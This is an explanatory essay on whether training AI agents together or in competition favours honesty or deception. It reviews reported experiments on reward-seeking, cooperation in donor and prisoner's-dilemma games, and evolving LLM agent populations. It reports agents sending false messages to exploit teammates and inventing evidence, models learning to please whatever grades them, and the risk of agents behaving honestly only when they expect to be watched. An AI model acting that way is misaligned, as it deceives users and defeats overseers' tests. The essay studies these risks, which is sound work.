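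Being copies of the same AI model should make agents honest only if their training also rewards them for one another's success. Copies are more alike than siblings, and robots that were clones evolved honest signals, but reinforcement learning usually rewards each agent for its own results, even when its opponent is a copy. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, one network controlled both teams, and they still competed for hundreds of millions of games.

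Even then, as a commenter pointed out, agents might be honest only with one another. Agents that detect and punish one another's lies could still fool a person who can't detect them. But Ngo's safer alternative, training a system to answer questions, has a related weakness, because a human grader who learns slowly resembles the fixed team that a selfish agent exploited with false messages. Those messages stopped benefiting the agent once the team re-adapted, and multi-agent training at least allows the victims to learn in this way.

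### Relative rewards and adaptation after release

Hammond and colleagues say competition would select for bad dispositions when training rewards agents for doing better than others, or when agents compete for a limited resource.

Relative reward, which pays each agent for its lead over its rival, turns any two-player game into a zero-sum game. If the agents' scores are u₁ and u₂, their relative rewards are u₁ − u₂ and u₂ − u₁, which always add up to zero. Suppose an action lowers an agent's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3. The agent loses 1 if it is rewarded for its own score, but gains 2 if it is rewarded for its lead.

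Relative rewards give agents a reason to mislead each other, but also a reason not to listen. In a two-player zero-sum game, a message that helps the sender must hurt the listener, so a listener that has adapted will ignore cheap talk. Relative rewards should therefore destroy useful communication, but they won't necessarily produce lasting lies. Misleading actions, such as bluffs in poker, are more durable because the other player can't simply ignore a bet.

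Hammond and colleagues' warning about adaptation after release applies even if nobody retrains the agents. Agents learn within a conversation, people and programs rewrite their instructions, and users stop using agents that do badly. These changes can happen faster than biological evolution.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows that such selection can occur without scheming. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions, answered arithmetic problems for pay. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents could not scheme because they had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rules.

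| Payment rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for each wrong answer | 37% | 94% |
| Charge for each unit of text written | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% |

Nobody wanted wrong answers under the second rule, but working through a problem took more text. The wrong answers weren't deception under the functional definition, because the agents earned the same whether or not anyone believed them. Still, honest work could disappear in a similar way if customers pay for speed and never check the result.

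### What the unpredictability argument establishes

Hammond and colleagues warn that co-adaptation could be open-ended and therefore fundamentally unpredictable. They cite *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which defines open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as new strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing every item up to t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions.

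- It is novel. For any t and any later T, some item T′ further on is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- It is learnable. Seeing more of the series always helps, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t′ comes after t and before T.

Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo's successive policies were both novel and learnable for human players, who could learn from each version and still lose to the next. By contrast, a television showing random static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns what static looks like, and one that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable.

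If a group of agents is open-ended, testing it once before release can't be enough, because its later strategies will eventually be harder to predict than its early ones. This follows from the definition of open-endedness, but the definition doesn't tell us whether any real group is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty levelled off after about a month of training for the agent in DeepMind's expanded XLand, which they attribute to the limited range of tasks and the size of the network.

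The argument also gives no reason to expect the surprises to be deceptive. A new strategy could just as well be a better way to prove that a claim is true. Because an open-ended system is learnable, an observer who keeps watching will keep getting better at predicting it, which is a reason to monitor agents after release. However, Hughes and colleagues warn that the strategies could become too complex for people to follow. The system would then no longer be open-ended for human observers, and they could no longer guide it.

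### How patient an agent must be

The argument that training agents together favours honesty depends largely on the agents interacting repeatedly. A liar gains once but may lose later if its victims punish it, warn others or choose another partner.

In the simulated market that Lei and colleagues built, a seller earned $4 from honestly selling a good product, $6 from passing off a bad one as good, and $1 from honestly selling a bad one. Suppose buyers never again trust a seller they have caught cheating, so from then on it can sell only bad products, honestly labelled. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the seller values a dollar from its next sale compared with a dollar now.

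If buyers catch every lie, permanent honesty is worth 4/(1 − δ) to the seller. Lying now is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ), which is $6 today and $1 from every later sale. Honesty pays when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. If buyers catch a lie only with probability q, the same comparison gives

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3q)

We can also read δ as the chance that the seller will make another sale. The last column then shows how long the seller must expect to stay in business.

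| Chance of catching a lie | Smallest δ at which honesty pays | Expected number of sales, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 0.985 | 68 |

A moderately patient seller will be honest about a delivery date, which every buyer can check. The seller must be far more patient to be honest about a hidden defect that one buyer in a hundred discovers. If it can reopen under a new name, getting caught does it almost no harm, however patient it is.

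Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated dealings with the same partner. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a donor can give up c to provide someone else with a larger benefit b. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. If everyone refuses to help agents known to have refused others, a donor who gives up c now receives b in the next round. Helping is therefore worthwhile when δb ≥ c, where δ is the weight the donor places on the next round's payoff. When b is twice c, δ must be at least 1/2.

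Cooperation collapses if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so helping in the round before earns no reward, and so on back to the start. Cooperation also collapses if only the two agents in an interaction know what happened. Public gossip can solve this second problem by giving agents reputations, but everyone refusing to help remains an equilibrium, so cooperation is not guaranteed.

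Zhu and colleagues then tested language models. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. Gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents learned to shun those that kept refusing to help, and could check suspicious gossip against their own experience. Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models did, cooperating when reputation made it worthwhile and refusing when it didn't. If honesty works the same way, more capable models may be honest only when they are likely to lose something by lying.

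Punishment can have a similar effect. In the game Diplomacy, an agent tuned to play against opponents that punish broken agreements kept more than 99% of its own.

### Cooperation over generations of language models

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models would develop such norms by themselves. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner twice, but a donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

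After each game, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. In a second version, a donor could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units.

| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Effect of allowing punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Took hold in three of five runs | Average resources rose |
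| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several runs rising and then crashing | Average resources fell substantially |
| GPT-4o | Declined in all five runs | Little change |

Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%, so the ability to punish doesn't produce cooperation by itself. In the three successful Claude runs, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs some minimum initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

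In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, survival depended on rank, a form of relative reward, but cooperation still spread in some groups. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that relative reward selects for selfishness. However, selection may not explain the increase in cooperation, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. A version with random replacement could check this by measuring the effect of rewriting without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues included one in their market experiment, but Vallinder and Hughes did not run an equivalent.

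Their results describe models from 2024. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each model wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the more successful attitudes spread until one took over. The ranges below cover 12 combinations of model and prompt.

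| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Aggressive takeovers, no mistakes | Aggressive takeovers, 10% of moves reversed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, aggressive strategies did worse than chance even when they started with a majority. Random mistakes removed most of this disadvantage, probably because an accidental betrayal can set off retaliation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas its older GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the earlier experiment. A company's older model may be a poor guide to its newer one, although the two studies used different games. Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude to adopt, so the study shows which of their strategies succeed but not which they would choose.

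In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had three models write strategies for games about shared resources and let agents copy the successful strategies. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up worse off. One likely reason is that an agent in a big group can't withhold its contribution from a single cheat without hurting everyone else, whereas in the donor game it could refuse one partner and still help the next.

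### Would a competitive habit carry over?

Even if competition teaches agents to deceive, they might deceive only in the game where they learned it. In the Bidding Arena, tactics from one contract helped agents win others, but hide-and-seek agents gained little from their experience when they moved to new tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to study this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the total amount held fixed, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn reward and doing that. Similarly, in a toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to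 dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

Suppose an agent trains on ten games. A feint that works in only one game gets reinforced in a tenth of its training. If misleading rivals is rewarded in all ten, every game reinforces a general habit of misleading them. If it is rewarded in five and punished in the other five, the agent does best by learning to tell which kind of game it is playing. An agent trained that way would be honest when it expected punishment and might lie when it didn't, so its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

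How often this happens in practice is unclear. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made one model increasingly inclined to please whatever graded it, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behaviour more broadly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this on one open model, including in subject areas that the training hadn't covered, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

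### Changing the training

Hammond and colleagues treat it as an open question whether rewarding agents for their lead over others makes them more prone to conflict. In any case, rewarding agents for their own results instead wouldn't be enough to prevent deception. The selfish agent that misled its team earned points only for its own exploration. Its false messages stopped helping it when it had an area to itself, so reducing competition for a resource may matter more than changing how the score is calculated.

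Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents with many different partners and, more tentatively, training them that way. Varied partners make it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one opponent's habits. For example, agents that had learned to beat one model in a hidden-role game gained no advantage against a new one. But if an agent still benefits from lying to varied partners, it will have learned lies that work on more of them. Variety is therefore safer if many of the partners can detect lies and respond to them.

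Training environments could reward cooperation directly. Agents can't learn complicated forms of cooperation until they have mastered simpler ones, so Hammond and colleagues propose presenting tasks in order of difficulty. They would also include situations in which an agent seems to be unobserved and could gain by betraying a partner, to catch bad behaviour before release. However, unless training also penalises false statements, rewarding agents for helping their team can teach them to lie for it, as it did the Among Us crewmates who invented evidence.

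Developers mostly test models one at a time, and testing them in groups is the easiest of these changes to make. A full run of the donor game cost Vallinder and Hughes about $10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Willis and Leibo had models write out their strategies and turn them into code, which let people inspect the strategies before release and simulate hundreds of agents. Group tests would need many runs, because the same Claude model succeeded in some groups and failed in others. The groups would also need to be as large and as mixed as those the model will join, since a model that cooperates with twelve copies of itself may not cooperate with hundreds of unfamiliar agents.
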